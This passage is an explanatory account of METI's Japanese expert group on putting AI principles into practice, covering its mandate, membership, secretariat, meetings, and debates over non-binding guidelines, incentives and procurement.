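# METI's Expert Group on How AI Principles Should Be Implemented: founding, mandate and membership

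## Why did METI set up the group, and what was it asked to do?

The Expert Group on How AI Principles Should be Implemented (AI原則の実践の在り方に関する検討会) was a panel of outside experts that advised Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) on AI governance. METI first convened it in June 2020, under another name. The government had adopted seven general principles for AI in March 2019, and METI wanted to know how companies and public bodies could act on them. The group worked across three fiscal years (April to March) and held its eighth meeting under the later name on 1 March 2023.

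METI is the ministry for industry, trade and energy. *我が国のAIガバナンスの在り方 ver. 1.0* (2021), a slide summary of the group's first interim report, carries the name of the ministry's Information Economy Division.

Japanese ministries take outside advice in two ways. Statutory councils (審議会) are based on legislation that empowers them to deliberate on policy and submit opinions. In its 1999 plan to reduce the number of these councils, *審議会等の整理合理化に関する基本的計画*, the Cabinet acknowledged complaints that officials were hiding behind them. A study group (検討会, *kentōkai*) is much less formal. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' guideline, *懇談会等行政運営上の会合の開催に関する指針*, covers informal meetings to which a minister repeatedly invites the same outside experts, a description that fits METI's group. Under the guideline, a ministry may not base the meeting on an ordinance, set voting rules, or label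 the experts' views in a way that makes them look like a collective decision. Officials should not write that they have "established" such a meeting, since the word suggests a standing organisation. A later government note, the Ministry of Justice's *審議会等及び懇談会等行政運営上の会合の運営について*, adds that the minister must be able to explain why the meeting exists and why these experts sit on it.

The group could therefore examine, criticise and suggest. It could not bind a company, and it could not bind METI either.

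### The Social Principles

The principles in question are the Government of Japan's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*. They begin with three basic philosophies:

- dignity, a society that respects human dignity and does not let AI control people's behaviour;
- diversity and inclusion, a society where people of different backgrounds can pursue their own well-being;
- sustainability, which covers both social disparities and the environment.

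Seven principles follow: human-centric; education and literacy; privacy protection; ensuring security; fair competition; fairness, accountability and transparency; and innovation. Under the human-centric principle, the use of AI must not infringe the fundamental rights that the Constitution and international standards guarantee. The security principle is based on the premise that AI cannot always handle rare events or deliberate attacks.

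The government addressed these seven principles to society at large, and especially to legislators and administrators. It expected developers and operators to follow a separate set of research and utilisation principles. METI's *AI Governance in Japan Ver. 1.1* (2021), the group's main report in English, therefore says in a footnote that companies need not cover all seven, because fair competition and innovation are mostly matters for the state.

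Companies that wanted to comply had little guidance. On privacy, the drafters asked that AI using personal data have "mechanisms to ensure accuracy and legitimacy", but didn't specify which mechanisms would suffice or who should check them. Takuya Izumi, the METI official who led the drafting of the later guidelines, gave an example of a possible harm at a Hitachi forum in October 2021, in remarks printed in Hitachi Hyoron's *社会から信頼されるAIを実現するためのAIガバナンス*. He said the data used to train a system may already contain discrimination, which the system then reproduces. He described the whole history of AI governance as an effort to enjoy the benefits of AI while dealing with harms of this kind.

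By then governments had largely agreed on the principles. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, published its AI principles in May 2019, and G20 leaders adopted a version of them the next month. METI described the debate as moving from "what" to "how".

### The government's instruction

In June 2019 the government adopted the AI Strategy 2019, which set targets for education, research, industry and ethics. In the Cabinet Office's follow-up a year later, officials added an item for fiscal 2020 to the chapter on ethics. They directed the Cabinet Office's science and innovation staff, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and METI to examine what form AI governance should take in Japan. The examination was to cover regulation, standardisation, guidelines and audits, and to take account of trends at home and abroad. Its aims were to make Japanese industry more competitive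 and to increase society's acceptance of AI.

Officials saw the two aims as connected. In the same chapter, they called greater social acceptance essential to the wider use of AI and described building mechanisms to guarantee the principles as an important task. On this reasoning, rules that reassure the public also help the firms that sell AI. The instruction does not rank the two aims or cover the harder case, in which a rule would reassure the public but burden the firms.

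On 17 July 2020 the Cabinet repeated the item in the Cabinet Office's annual Integrated Innovation Strategy, *統合イノベーション戦略 2020* (2020), and assigned it to the same three bodies. The strategy added that the spread of AI in society would depend on how Japan secured fairness, transparency and explainability.

METI later cited both documents as the basis of the group's work, but the group first met before the July strategy. According to METI's *第1回 AI社会実装アーキテクチャー検討会* (2020), the agenda of the opening meeting on 30 June 2020, officials handed out a draft report and summaries of interviews that day. The follow-up dates from the same month. It seems likely that METI's staff had begun the work earlier and that the instruction gave it a formal mandate.

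### One group, two names

In its first year the group was called AI社会実装アーキテクチャー検討会, roughly "study group on architecture for the social implementation of AI". METI (2021) translated this as the Expert Group on Architecture for AI Principles to be Practiced (the Architecture Group). In the next fiscal year it became the Expert Group on How AI Principles Should Be Implemented (the Expert Group), the name most people know. METI's *第１回 AI原則の実践の在り方に関する検討会 議事次第* (2021) is the agenda of the first meeting under that name, on 11 May 2021. METI restarted the meeting numbers at one, although the meeting's papers included a summary of the Architecture Group's fifth meeting.

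METI has described the link between the Expert Group and the Architecture Group in slightly different ways. *AI原則の実践の在り方に関する検討会の趣旨*, METI's purpose paper for fiscal 2021, describes a single study group that had gone by another name the year before. The English report calls the Expert Group the "successor" of the Architecture Group and mentions that it had a wider range of experts. Either way, the group that met in 2020 was not yet called the Expert Group. The names are easy to confuse because the July 2021 report has the new name on its cover but revises a report that the Architecture Group had issued that January.

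*AIに関する国際的なルールメイキングと生成AIのインパクト*, 上河辺's survey for the Japanese foundation JIPDEC, also wrongly dates the group's start to June 2021. METI's agenda puts the first meeting about three weeks earlier.

### Fiscal 2020: mapping the layers

METI summarized the group's first year in its purpose paper for the second. It wrote that the group had sorted out the elements of AI governance and proposed a layered structure, the "architecture" in the group's original name, to make the debate easier to survey.

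The group's work initially focused more on manufacturing. At the opening meeting, METI asked members to comment on a survey of AI in visual inspection (checking products by camera) and suggest additions to a guide. The guest speakers came from the food maker Kewpie and the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, a public research body that was writing guidelines on the quality of machine learning.

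The members then raised questions about the guidance's scope, which METI's *第１回 AI社会実装アーキテクチャー検討会 議事概要* (2020) records without naming the speakers. Some wanted guidance divided by use because errors matter more in some uses than in others. Hardly anyone minds a wrong book recommendation, for example. One participant pointed out that guidance common to every use would be as general as the principles, so anything more concrete had to be divided, but could not picture the divisions falling into a few neat patterns. Others asked whether a company was accountable to the business that bought the system or to the end consumer.

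A layered structure allowed for both common guidance and rules on particular uses. Before drawing it up, the group had to define AI governance. It settled on stakeholders' design and operation of technological, organisational and social systems that keep the risks of using AI at "levels acceptable to stakeholders" and make the most of its positive impact. This definition is broad enough to cover a test for biased output or a company's review committee as well as a statute, and the goal is to keep risk tolerable, not to eliminate it. But stakeholders may disagree about what is acceptable. METI conceded that countries agreed on matching regulation to risk, but not on how to assess or classify the risks. The group defined "AI" itself more narrowly than the Social Principles did, as mainly machine learning rather than "highly complex information systems in general".

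The definition drew on the work of a different METI panel, the Study Group on a New Governance Model in Society 5.0. Society 5.0 is the government's term for a society that it hopes will follow the information society and use AI, robotics and connected devices for both economic growth and human well-being. In July 2020, the panel published a report on how law should change to suit Society 5.0. According to METI's summary, the panel argued that detailed legal duties cannot keep pace with digital technology, so they miss new risks and obstruct useful innovation. It proposed goal-based governance, in which the law specifies the value to attain and lets companies choose how to attain it.

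Because companies hold most of the information that regulators lack, the panel wanted them to disclose it and explain how their conduct served the goal. It proposed several forms of checking, from self-assessment to external audit, depending on the risk. It also wanted penalties large enough to give companies a reason to comply. If a company had done its best but the uncertainty of an AI system still led to harm, the panel thought finding the cause would be more useful than punishing the company.

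Because a goal can be hard to apply on its own, the panel recommended non-binding guidelines and standards to link the goal to daily operations. In the passage METI quoted in its slides, the panel argued that these would make the law more predictable, above all for small firms that cannot pay for much compliance work.

The Architecture Group adopted this general framework and used it to classify the AI rules it had found in Japan and abroad. The examples below come from its July 2021 report.

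| Layer | What belongs to it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Values to protect, whatever the technology | The Social Principles; the OECD's AI principles |
| Horizontal intermediate rules | Guidelines, binding regulation and international standards that apply across sectors | Singapore's Model Framework; the European Commission's proposed AI regulation |
| Rules for specific targets | Rules for one use, one sector or the government's own AI | Illinois's law on AI in video interviews; Japan's traffic law for automated vehicles |
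| Monitoring and enforcement | Checks on conduct, and what follows from a breach | Technical documentation; reports of serious incidents |

To see how the layers connect, suppose an employer uses software to assess recorded interviews with job applicants. The employer's goal comes from the sixth Social Principle, on fairness, accountability and transparency. But the principle provides no method for testing the software for bias and doesn't indicate who in the company should answer for the result.

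At the next layer down, a cross-sector guideline provides some method. Singapore's Model Framework begins with the principle that organisations should make AI decisions explainable, transparent and fair. It then covers internal governance, the degree of human involvement in a decision, operations management, and communication with the people concerned. A bank that scores loan applications could use the same text. METI called this structure the integration approach, because it works the principles into a company's ordinary practice. Japan's communications ministry had used the commentary approach in its own guidelines, which explain the principles one by one.

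The third layer is the first to include a rule specifically about job interviews. Illinois requires employers to notify applicants and obtain their consent before using AI on a recorded interview. This rule covers only part of the principle, because applicants learn that AI is involved but not whether it treats them fairly. The fourth layer involves checking compliance. For example, the European Commission's proposal requires providers of high-risk systems to give documents to the authorities on request.

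The layers are less distinct in practice than in the table. The European proposal is a cross-sector law, but it classifies recruitment software as high-risk and requires, among other things, relevant and representative data for training and testing. METI itself used the term "hybrid framework" for the proposal's mix of cross-sector and use-specific regulation of remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places.

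### Fiscal 2021: horizontal intermediate rules

METI then asked the renamed group to concentrate on the second layer, horizontal intermediate rules. METI's slides from January 2021 show why. They put the Social Principles at the top, as a goal that government and companies share, and each company's voluntary measures at the bottom. Between the two was a gap, with a note that people were calling for a guideline to fill it. Horizontal intermediate rules also include binding regulation, so the choice of layer did not by itself decide between law and voluntary guidance, but the purpose paper for the year was already about a guideline.

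METI set out three tasks in that paper. The group was to examine how to put the principles into practice, building on the layers and focusing on the intermediate rules. It was to advise those drafting the "AI Governance Guidelines (provisional title)" on content and direction. It could also take up related questions as they arose.

The second task gave the members the fairly narrow role of guiding the text, since METI distinguished them from the people who wrote it. At the first meeting of the year, on 11 May 2021, officials presented a draft of the guidelines and proposed replies to public comments on the interim report. METI published the guidelines that July as the Governance Guidelines for Implementation of AI Principles, which are not legally binding, and issued a revised version in January 2022.

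### Fiscal 2022: the guidelines in use

In the third year, the focus shifted to whether the guidelines were useful to companies. METI's *AI原則の実践の在り方に関する検討会 今年度の進め方*, the paper on that year's work, asked the group to evaluate the guidelines in operation. Based on companies' actual practices, the members were to identify difficulties in AI governance, judge whether the guidelines needed another revision and in what direction, and consider how to spread the practice of AI governance further.

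METI also planned to collect and publish company cases, and wanted the group's advice on what they should contain. The cases were meant to show a wide range of firms everything they should attend to and how the guidelines could help. The group was also to remain a place for sharing information about AI governance, including developments abroad, and to discuss any further measures that might become necessary.

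This fits the goal-based model fairly closely. The Society 5.0 panel had wanted the authorities to keep evaluating the effects of guidelines and standards and to revise them accordingly. But the group had little time to do this. METI's *第６回 AI原則の実践の在り方に関する検討会 議事次第* (2022) shows that officials presented the year's plan on 5 December 2022, eight months into the fiscal year.

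## Who sat on the group, and who ran it?

The group grew from 13 members to 19, and most of the original members stayed. METI listed 13 people for the opening meeting in June 2020, and ten of them were still members in March 2023. They were professors, company managers, a lawyer, an insurer and an auditor. METI had added a second lawyer, Tomokazu Saito of LAB-01 Law Office, by the next meeting in September 2020. Five more people had joined by the time the group issued its July 2021 report.

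Toshiya Watanabe, a professor at the University of Tokyo's Institute for Future Initiatives, chaired the group under both its names. METI's June 2020 list had no chair marked, and Watanabe first appears as chair in the September attendance list, *第2回 AI社会実装アーキテクチャー検討会 出席者名簿*. He expected to miss the October meeting, and METI listed Tatsuhiko Yamamoto of Keio University Law School as acting chair in *第3回 AI社会実装アーキテクチャー検討会 出席者名簿*. METI listed Yamamoto as an ordinary member again in December, so he seems to have filled in only once.

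Under METI's draft rules of May 2021, the chair would decide whether to withhold a particular paper from publication. Watanabe also chaired the study group on the later AI Guidelines for Business, according to *第9回 AI事業者ガイドライン検討会 委員名簿* (2026), a roster from Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA).

### The members and their fields

METI's rosters give members' names and posts but not the reasons they were chosen. Its English report describes the kinds of expertise METI brought together, without naming the members who had them. The table below therefore only approximately matches those kinds of expertise to the 19 members on METI's roster for 17 January 2022. AIST is the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology.

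| Background | Members in January 2022 | What the expertise was for |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Toshiya Watanabe (University of Tokyo) | Chairing the discussion |
| Law professors and practising lawyers | Naoto Ikegai and Mihoko Sumida (Hitotsubashi University); Tatsuhiko Yamamoto (Keio University); Tomokazu Saito (LAB-01 Law Office); Shinnosuke Fukuoka (Nishimura & Asahi) | How AI relates to the constitution, civil law and the law on personal information; co-regulation |
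| AI research and standards | Satoshi Hara (Osaka University); Roy Sugimura and Yoshiki Seo (AIST) | Explainable AI; international standards |
| Companies | Shunichi Amemiya (NTT Data); Katsuya Uenoyama (PKSHA Technology); Takayoshi Kawakami (Industrial Growth Platform; Japan Deep Learning Association); Kenzaburo Tamaru (Microsoft Japan); Kaoru Chujo (SoW Insight); Tomoaki Maruyama (Panasonic) | Experience of developing and using AI; putting AI principles into practice |
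| Insurance and audit | Yoshihiro Tsuchiya (Tokio Marine & Nichido Fire Insurance); Kazuya Miyamura (PricewaterhouseCoopers Aarata) | How insurance and auditing relate to AI |
| Consumer bodies | Yukiko Furuya (Consumer Conference for Sustainability); Etsuko Masuda (Japan Association of Consumer Affairs Specialists) | The consumer's point of view |

Co-regulation, in which the state and private companies share rule-making, is close to what METI had in mind for AI. Explainable AI, which is research into why a system produced a given result, mattered because METI saw the group's main subject as governance that makes up for how little of an AI system's behavior can be explained.

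Insurance and audit were both relevant to the panel's work on ethical principles. Tsuchiya headed the department at Tokio Marine that underwrites policies for businesses, so his job involved judging companies' risks. Auditors check whether a company's conduct matches its account of itself, and the outline of the guidelines in the July 2021 report included internal audits and outside evaluation.

The standards specialists served a commercial purpose as well as a technical one, because Japanese companies want to sell AI systems abroad and METI considered it essential that Japan's approach fit with those of other countries. Seo worked at AIST's centre for promoting standardisation. At a meeting in December 2022, Sugimura briefed the other members on SC 42, the international committee that writes AI standards, according to METI's agenda.

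At least one member, Shinnosuke Fukuoka, was also appointed to a second body. Nishimura & Asahi's *Shinnosuke Fukuoka appointed as a Member of the AI Social Implementation Architecture* (2020) announced his appointment to both the study group and an "AI Social Implementation Guide Working Group". The name suggests that the working group dealt with the practical guide that members discussed in June 2020. METI's rosters for the study group do not cover the working group.

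### Changes of membership

The group's main enlargement followed public criticism. METI invited comments on the group's interim report from 15 January to 13 February 2021 and received 18, some from abroad. That July it published summaries of the comments and its replies in *「我が国のAIガバナンスの在り方 ver. 1.0（AI社会実装アーキテクチャー検討会 中間報告書）」の意見募集に寄せられた御意見について* (2021). One commenter warned that profiling, or an assessment that underestimated risk, could lead to discrimination against consumers. The commenter thought the group lacked the consumer's point of view, judging by its membership. METI replied that it had decided to add members with that point of view for the final report.

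Those members were Furuya and Masuda. METI also added Sugimura, Seo and SoW Insight president Chujo, but did not connect these three to any particular comment in its replies.

METI responded less fully to a second request, in which a commenter asked it to hear from experts on ending discrimination and from members of minorities. METI answered that it had added members to increase diversity, but none of the 19 posts is at an organisation that represents a minority or works mainly against discrimination. Some of the law professors may well know the subject, but knowing it is different from representing the people affected.

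The consumer representatives also joined late. METI circulated the new list of members on 11 May 2021, at the meeting where officials presented a draft of the guidelines. By then the group had settled its layered structure and published its interim report. Furuya and Masuda had about two months before METI issued the first version, but they were members throughout the work on the January 2022 revision and on the guidelines' use in fiscal 2022.

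The other changes were replacements within a company. Panasonic's first member was Takenobu Aoshima, a general manager for data analysis. Tomoaki Maruyama stood in for him in September 2020 and took over the seat in the next fiscal year. By 5 December 2022, METI was listing a manager named Kita for NTT Data in place of Shunichi Amemiya, and one named Kawabata for Tokio Marine in place of Yoshihiro Tsuchiya. Kawabata had also succeeded Tsuchiya as head of an underwriting department there.

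This pattern suggests that some seats were tied to the employer, but other members kept theirs when they changed jobs. Naoto Ikegai moved from Toyo University to Hitotsubashi University, and Takayoshi Kawakami left Industrial Growth Platform for another company, ATAC. METI's last roster, dated 1 March 2023, has the same 19 names as the one from December.

The early lists show expected attendance as well as membership. For October 2020, METI expected Watanabe, Uenoyama and Hara to be absent and Fukuoka to stay only for the opening, which would have left ten of the 14 members for most of the discussion. From fiscal 2021 the rosters list only the members, so they don't show who took part in a given meeting.

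### Links to the Cabinet Office's council

The Cabinet Office had its own council on the Social Principles, which shared few members with METI's group. Fukuoka was the only member of METI's group among the council members present at a meeting on 17 September 2021, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes, *令和3年度 第2回 人間中心のAI社会原則会議 議事要旨* (2021). NTT Data and AIST each had different people on the two bodies. For instance, a senior adviser from NTT Data sat on the council, while the company's head of research and development sat on METI's group.

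METI could still follow the council's work directly through Itaru Nomura, an official who attended the September meeting for the ministry and whom METI listed in its group's secretariat that autumn. The council also included people from fields that METI's group did not cover, such as an executive of the Japan Medical Association.

### The secretariat

A secretariat prepares a study group's papers, drafts and minutes. METI's Information Economy Division ran this group's secretariat with a research company under contract. In fiscal 2020 the company was Nomura Research Institute, and METI listed only the company under "secretariat", with METI officials under a separate heading. In fiscal 2021 and 2022 the company was Mizuho Research & Technologies, and METI listed officials and contractor together. The rosters do not show how METI and the companies divided the work.

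The secretariat had considerable influence over what members discussed. On 11 May 2021, it gave three of the four presentations, including the one on the draft guidelines. A consul from Japan's office in Strasbourg gave the fourth.

Two METI officials, Takuya Izumi and Hiroki Habuka, appear on every roster from June 2020 to January 2022 that lists the ministry's staff. Izumi, the guidelines' lead drafter, was a planning coordinator for information policy. Habuka began as a deputy director and later became coordinator for governance strategy and international affairs. Yohei Matsuda, the head of the division, also appears on several of the 2020 rosters.

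By December 2022 all the METI officials on the January list had left the secretariat. Tachibana and Iino now held Izumi's and Habuka's posts, and Ito had joined as the third official. The new officials could learn the history of the guidelines from Watanabe, 16 other members from January and Mizuho.

### Hiroki Habuka

Habuka is a lawyer who qualified in Japan and New York. The OECD's *Hiroki Habuka*, a biography from his time at METI, mentions earlier work at the World Trade Organization, Japan's Financial Services Agency and two law firms. At METI he was responsible for a new regulatory framework for digital society, covering AI governance, privacy, data security and online platforms.

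His other work at the ministry helps explain where the group's ideas came from. *Hiroki Habuka*, a profile from CSIS, the Washington think tank where he is a non-resident fellow, names him as a lead author of METI's papers "Governance Innovation" and "Agile Governance". The first was the Society 5.0 panel's report, so an official serving the group had helped write the text it relied on most.

Habuka had left METI by 5 December 2022, when he returned to the group as a guest. The agenda describes him as a project professor at Kyoto University's law school and chief executive of the company Smart Governance. It lists him with a manager from the electronics company NEC, under an item on NEC's AI governance.

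He later joined the working group for the AI Guidelines for Business, which METI ran and the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications observed. According to the World Economic Forum's *Hiroki Habuka*, he also advises the government as an expert, consults for leading companies and makes policy recommendations as a director of the AI Governance Association.

So a former official now advises companies in a field whose government guidance he helped shape. This has benefits, since few people know the reasoning behind the guidelines as well as he does, but it also gives him a professional interest in the approach he promoted at METI. The December 2022 agenda listed both of his new posts, so members could take them into account.

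### Was the membership balanced?

Many of the group's members came from companies, which the guidelines were meant to influence. If the insurer and the audit firm count as companies, business had seven of the 13 seats in June 2020, seven of 14 that autumn and eight of 19 from 2021, so it lost its narrow majority as the group grew. Including the two practising lawyers, whose firms may also have business clients, would raise the last figure to ten. Consumer bodies went from no seats to two.

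These members had different interests. NTT Data and Panasonic might have to pay to change how they developed AI systems. An audit firm could gain work if companies sought outside evaluation. Microsoft Japan belonged to a multinational that had published its own AI principles.

There is a reasonable case for including so many practitioners. METI reported that members of an industry group had tried to turn AI principles into in-house rules and concluded that they needed a practical guide to connect the two. An official or a professor would have had trouble learning this alone. A single company also rarely builds and operates a whole AI system. One firm may provide the data, another the model and a third the service, and their staff know where responsibility becomes unclear. One speaker at the Cabinet Office's council wanted more businesses to join such committees to give feedback and help spread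 the principles.

The objection to the group's membership is that some members' employers would bear the burden of binding rules, which gave those members a reason to oppose them. One response to the public consultation called for METI to abandon the non-binding approach. Another argued that principles require concrete measures and some limits on conduct, and that companies should accept the burden. The group's July 2021 report supported non-binding guidelines. It considered binding cross-sector requirements unnecessary for the time being, citing "the opinions of industries" and the prospect of improving consumers' own knowledge through a government handbook on using AI.

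This is fairly weak evidence that the company members decided the matter. The industry opinions in the report were mostly submissions from firms and trade associations to the European Commission, and METI could have read these whoever sat on the group. Some respondents to METI's own consultation also favoured a non-binding approach. Study groups have no voting rules, so it is hard to infer from the number of seats whose argument prevailed, and METI's minutes do not name the speakers.

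METI described the group's company members as coming from firms with great experience of AI, but the report's particular concern was firms with little. It warned that pressing beginners to adopt the sophisticated governance used by experienced firms could hold back the use of AI. No small-business association had a seat to represent these beginners. No trade union had a seat either, although the rules the group studied included one on AI in job interviews.

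One participant pointed out another gap at the meeting on 17 January 2022. During a discussion of American policy, the participant said that economic security (which includes a country's dependence on foreign suppliers for critical technology) and geopolitics were becoming important to the regulation of AI and data. According to METI's minutes, the participant believed that experts in this field had been largely missing from the discussions so far, and suggested working with outside advisers.

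Another participant felt that Japan had discussed human rights and democracy too little in connection with AI. The speaker was particularly worried about systems that infer people's emotions and how they might affect the constitutional freedom of thought. METI had included expertise on AI and the constitution from the start, so the problem was too little discussion more than too few specialists.

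METI created no new seat for economic security. The fiscal 2022 rosters list replacements for NTT Data and Tokio Marine but no additional members. Officials may have consulted advisers outside the group, who would not appear on the rosters.

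## What happened at the meetings, and how much of it is public?

The group met 13 times in under three years, five times as the Architecture Group and eight times as the Expert Group. Nearly all the meetings were online, and METI scheduled two hours for each, or 26 hours in total. The last Architecture Group meeting was on 5 March 2021, according to METI's agenda. The table below follows the agendas, except for October 2020, where it follows the minutes.

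| Date | Main business | Outside speakers |
|---|---|---|
| **Architecture Group** | | |
| 30 June 2020 | AI in visual inspection; scope of a practical guide | Kewpie; AIST |
| 7 September 2020 | Outline of the guide; member Saito on ethics, accountability and liability | None listed |
| 23 October 2020 | Purpose of a non-binding guideline; incentives | None mentioned in the minutes |
| 11 December 2020 | International trends; draft interim report | None listed |
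| 5 March 2021 | Public comments; outline of the Governance Guidelines | Japan Business Council in Europe |
| **Expert Group** | | |
| 11 May 2021 | Draft guidelines; European rules | Japan's consulate in Strasbourg |
| 6 July 2021 | Draft report and guidelines; member Maruyama on Panasonic | None listed |
| 5 November 2021 | Ways to make AI governance effective; new public comments | People Analytics & HR Technology Association; DataRobot Japan |
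| 17 January 2022 | Guidelines version 1.1; American policy | Mercari |
| 7 March 2022 | Results so far and remaining tasks | Fujitsu; Mori Hamada & Matsumoto (law firm, Singapore office); World Economic Forum's Japan centre |
| 5 December 2022 | Plan for the year; member Sugimura on standards | NEC; Hiroki Habuka |
| 3 February 2023 | Company practice; member Maruyama on Panasonic | Citadel AI |
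| 1 March 2023 | Treaty negotiations; future direction | Fujitsu; Japan's consulate in Strasbourg |

Most of the guests spoke for companies or business associations, and none of those listed came from a consumer body or trade union. Some already had ties to the members. According to slides METI published, for example, Fumiko Kudo of the World Economic Forum's centre held a visiting post at the University of Tokyo institute where Watanabe worked, and had contributed to a book Yamamoto edited.

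### The working group of 2020

In 2020 a separate working group dealt with the text of the practical guide, the AI社会実装ガイド (roughly, "guide to implementing AI in society"). It had met at least twice by 7 September, when METI gave the Architecture Group the minutes of the working group's second meeting and an outline of the guide.

Its third meeting, on 13 October, was mostly about wording. METI's minutes record a preference for defining risk broadly, so readers would see that the guide covered more than physical damage. One participant argued that if people's own decisions are supposed to come first, a recommendation engine that steers them without their noticing could be a large risk. The main group had used a wrong book recommendation as its example of a harmless error, so the same technology could look trivial or serious depending on which harm people had in mind.

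Participants also found the Social Principles hard to apply to a company, since some principles had nothing to do with business and others were too vague. One suggestion was to avoid a list of things companies "should" do. A guide meant to help business grow could instead describe what was good enough for now.

By March 2021 officials were presenting an outline of "AI Governance Guidelines (provisional title)", and the practical guide had disappeared from the agendas. The guide probably turned into the guidelines. On the cover of the finished guidelines, METI credits an AI Governance Guidelines Working Group under the Expert Group, so a working group was still responsible for the text in 2021.

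### Why follow a guideline that nobody enforces?

Members discussed legal liability well before there was a guideline to follow. According to METI's minutes, one participant suggested in September 2020 that liability could be an incentive for soft law (guidelines and standards without legal force), presumably because a company that had followed a recognised standard would be in a better position if its system later caused harm. Another participant favoured sparing companies unreasonable liability, but pointed out that users cannot easily judge the reliability of a black-box system and would need some form of audit or outside evaluation.

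The problem came up more directly in October, when a participant supported a non-binding guideline because it would not obstruct innovation, but added that without enforcement companies would need some other reason to use it. Insurance was one possible model, since insurers can give a company credit for good practice when they assess its risk. Another participant proposed that companies selling to consumers disclose how they govern AI. METI's minutes also record a participant who agreed with the non-binding approach but could not picture what problem the guideline was meant to solve.

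In May 2021 participants again asked for a mechanism to make the guidelines effective. METI's minutes say only that work on incentives should continue.

Concrete proposals followed on 6 July, three days before METI published the guidelines. One was to give companies that complied extra points in government procurement, which a participant expected to be very effective. Another was to link the guidelines to the Corporate Governance Code, the Tokyo Stock Exchange's code for listed companies. Companies already have a strong motive to follow the code because they have to file reports under it and it is closely tied to the market segment in which their shares trade.

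Both proposals depend on knowing which companies comply. The guidelines let each company choose its own measures, so a purchasing officer would have no simple test to apply. METI's minutes show that members recognized this problem, and one asked for a common framework for demonstrating compliance. Another wanted regular monitoring of how companies used the guidelines and a way for consumers and small firms to complain. There was also a warning that the group could not avoid debating binding law forever.

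#### The secretariat's survey of methods

In November 2021, officials presented a survey of what other governments were doing. METI divided the methods into direct ones, in which governments monitor companies and punish breaches, and indirect ones, in which they encourage companies to act voluntarily.

A government could regulate AI directly in two ways. It could pass a cross-sector law and set up an expert body to support it, as the European Commission had proposed and as a draft ordinance in Shenzhen would have done. Or it could leave enforcement to existing regulators. The US Federal Trade Commission had issued AI guidance based on its general powers over unfair and deceptive practices. Britain had also relied on separate regulators, but was reconsidering because their rules were inconsistent and sometimes overlapped.

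The first indirect method, which Japan, Singapore and Australia had chosen, combined a non-binding guideline with published examples and more detailed rules that industry writes for itself. The second was procurement, and Canada provided the most developed example. The Canadian government has to assess the impact of the automated decision systems it uses. Officials answer 48 questions about risk and 33 about measures that reduce it, and the score places the system at one of four levels of impact. Guidance recommends making the assessment a condition of contracts with suppliers, so a rule for the government also affects companies that want its business.

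According to the survey, suppliers in pilot projects in Britain found some ethical criteria vague or irrelevant to the work. They thought audits might be useful but wanted to know who would carry them out.

Members suggested adding co-regulation as a category between direct and indirect methods. A participant also distinguished between putting AI requirements into public contracts to meet an agency's special needs and doing so to change the whole market through the government's buying power. According to METI's minutes, another participant said soft law was a way of finding the best rule and was never meant to avoid hard law. On that view, it mattered that METI had called binding cross-sector duties unnecessary only "at this stage".

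#### The obstacles to using procurement

In January 2022 a participant asked METI to explain more concretely, in its replies to the public, the benefits of following the guidelines. The secretariat said it would consider the point, according to METI's minutes.

The March meeting examined two possible answers. The first was Singapore's experience. A computer industry body there had promoted the government's Model Framework, and about 75 companies had endorsed it early on. The speaker knew of no payments or privileges for companies that used it, and the framework did not provide for monitoring. The figure shows that companies will sign up without a reward, but it shows little about whether they changed how they build AI, which is much harder to count.

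The second was Kudo's talk on procurement. Members asked whether a government could write a specification around goals, in keeping with METI's general approach. Kudo admitted that this was hard and recommended setting goals for each stage of a project and revising them after a trial. Public buyers have to treat bidders equally, but attempts to apply the Forum's procurement guidelines in Japan had shown that doing this too strictly makes it harder to develop a system in small steps or to learn from the supplier over time.

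Participants also raised more practical problems. Government IT contracts did not cap the damages a supplier might owe, and it was unclear what form of contract suited projects that change as they go. METI's minutes mention work with the Digital Agency, which is responsible for the government's own digital services, to adapt purchasing methods to Japan. The bonus points of July 2021 therefore look less simple than they had sounded, because the government would have to change how it buys AI before it could use its purchases to influence companies.

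In December 2022, during the guidelines' second year, participants reported that companies were still asking for clearer procedures. One attributed this to the guidelines not saying what happens to a company that does not follow them. The participant argued that companies would see the benefit of avoiding the consequences if METI described them. Another recommended presenting AI risks to managers as legal and marketing risks, because managers found human rights risk hard to picture. METI's minutes also record a warning against treating compliance as a guarantee, since the public had refused to accept some things companies had done in data protection that no guideline prohibited.

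At the last meeting, a member asked what had become of the incentives that members had proposed 20 months earlier. The secretariat replied that they remained important and that it was still studying procurement and the Corporate Governance Code. Officials were also studying how the law itself might give companies better incentives.

One participant then questioned the premise of the non-binding approach. According to METI's minutes, the participant said that many companies found it burdensome to work out their own system and simply wanted to know what they had to do, so a legal minimum might reduce their workload. This is a fairly strong point, because the case for soft law had rested on sparing companies unnecessary burdens. But start-ups might still find a fixed minimum expensive, as a participant had argued in December.

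Procurement remained on the government's agenda. According to Kudo's slides for a later government study group, in August 2024 the prime minister named four principles for designing AI rules, one of which was that the government itself should buy and use AI properly. The slides do not attribute this principle to METI's group.

### Pressure from abroad and from customers

Foreign law gave some companies a reason to act that METI could not give them. In March 2022, Fujitsu's speaker was concerned that Japanese companies were giving less attention to the proposed European AI regulation than they had given to Europe's data protection law. A year later, a participant said that global Japanese companies would have to follow binding European rules anyway, so Europe would end up deciding the rules. The secretariat said that making rules compatible across the world was a task for the future.

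The consuls from Strasbourg briefed members on the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union. By March 2023 the Council was negotiating a treaty on AI. The first draft dealt mainly with the public sector, partly because the United States would have found it hard to regulate private companies. It would also have required each country to let people who were harmed go to court. The group had repeatedly raised concerns about consumer redress too, and at that last meeting a participant still considered it inadequate.

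In October 2020 a participant said that large firms were drawing up their own AI checklists and pushing them onto start-ups. Some asked in general terms for evidence of how a system had been developed, and the start-ups spent many hours trying to work out what would satisfy them. In July 2021 a participant asked METI to clarify the purpose of the guidelines' "action targets", so that large firms would not force smaller ones to meet all of them. METI promised to bear this in mind when publicising the guidelines.

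A guideline that is voluntary for a large company can therefore be close to compulsory for its supplier. METI promised publicity, but that does not stop a customer from writing the targets into a contract. Rewarding compliance in procurement could make the problem worse if a main contractor had to show that its suppliers also complied.

Some companies wanted a checklist they could adopt without much thought, while others wanted to understand the reasons behind it and adapt it. According to METI's minutes, a participant warned in March 2021 that AI risks change too quickly for a fixed list, and that companies might take completing it as proof of safety.

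### Sorting guidance by risk

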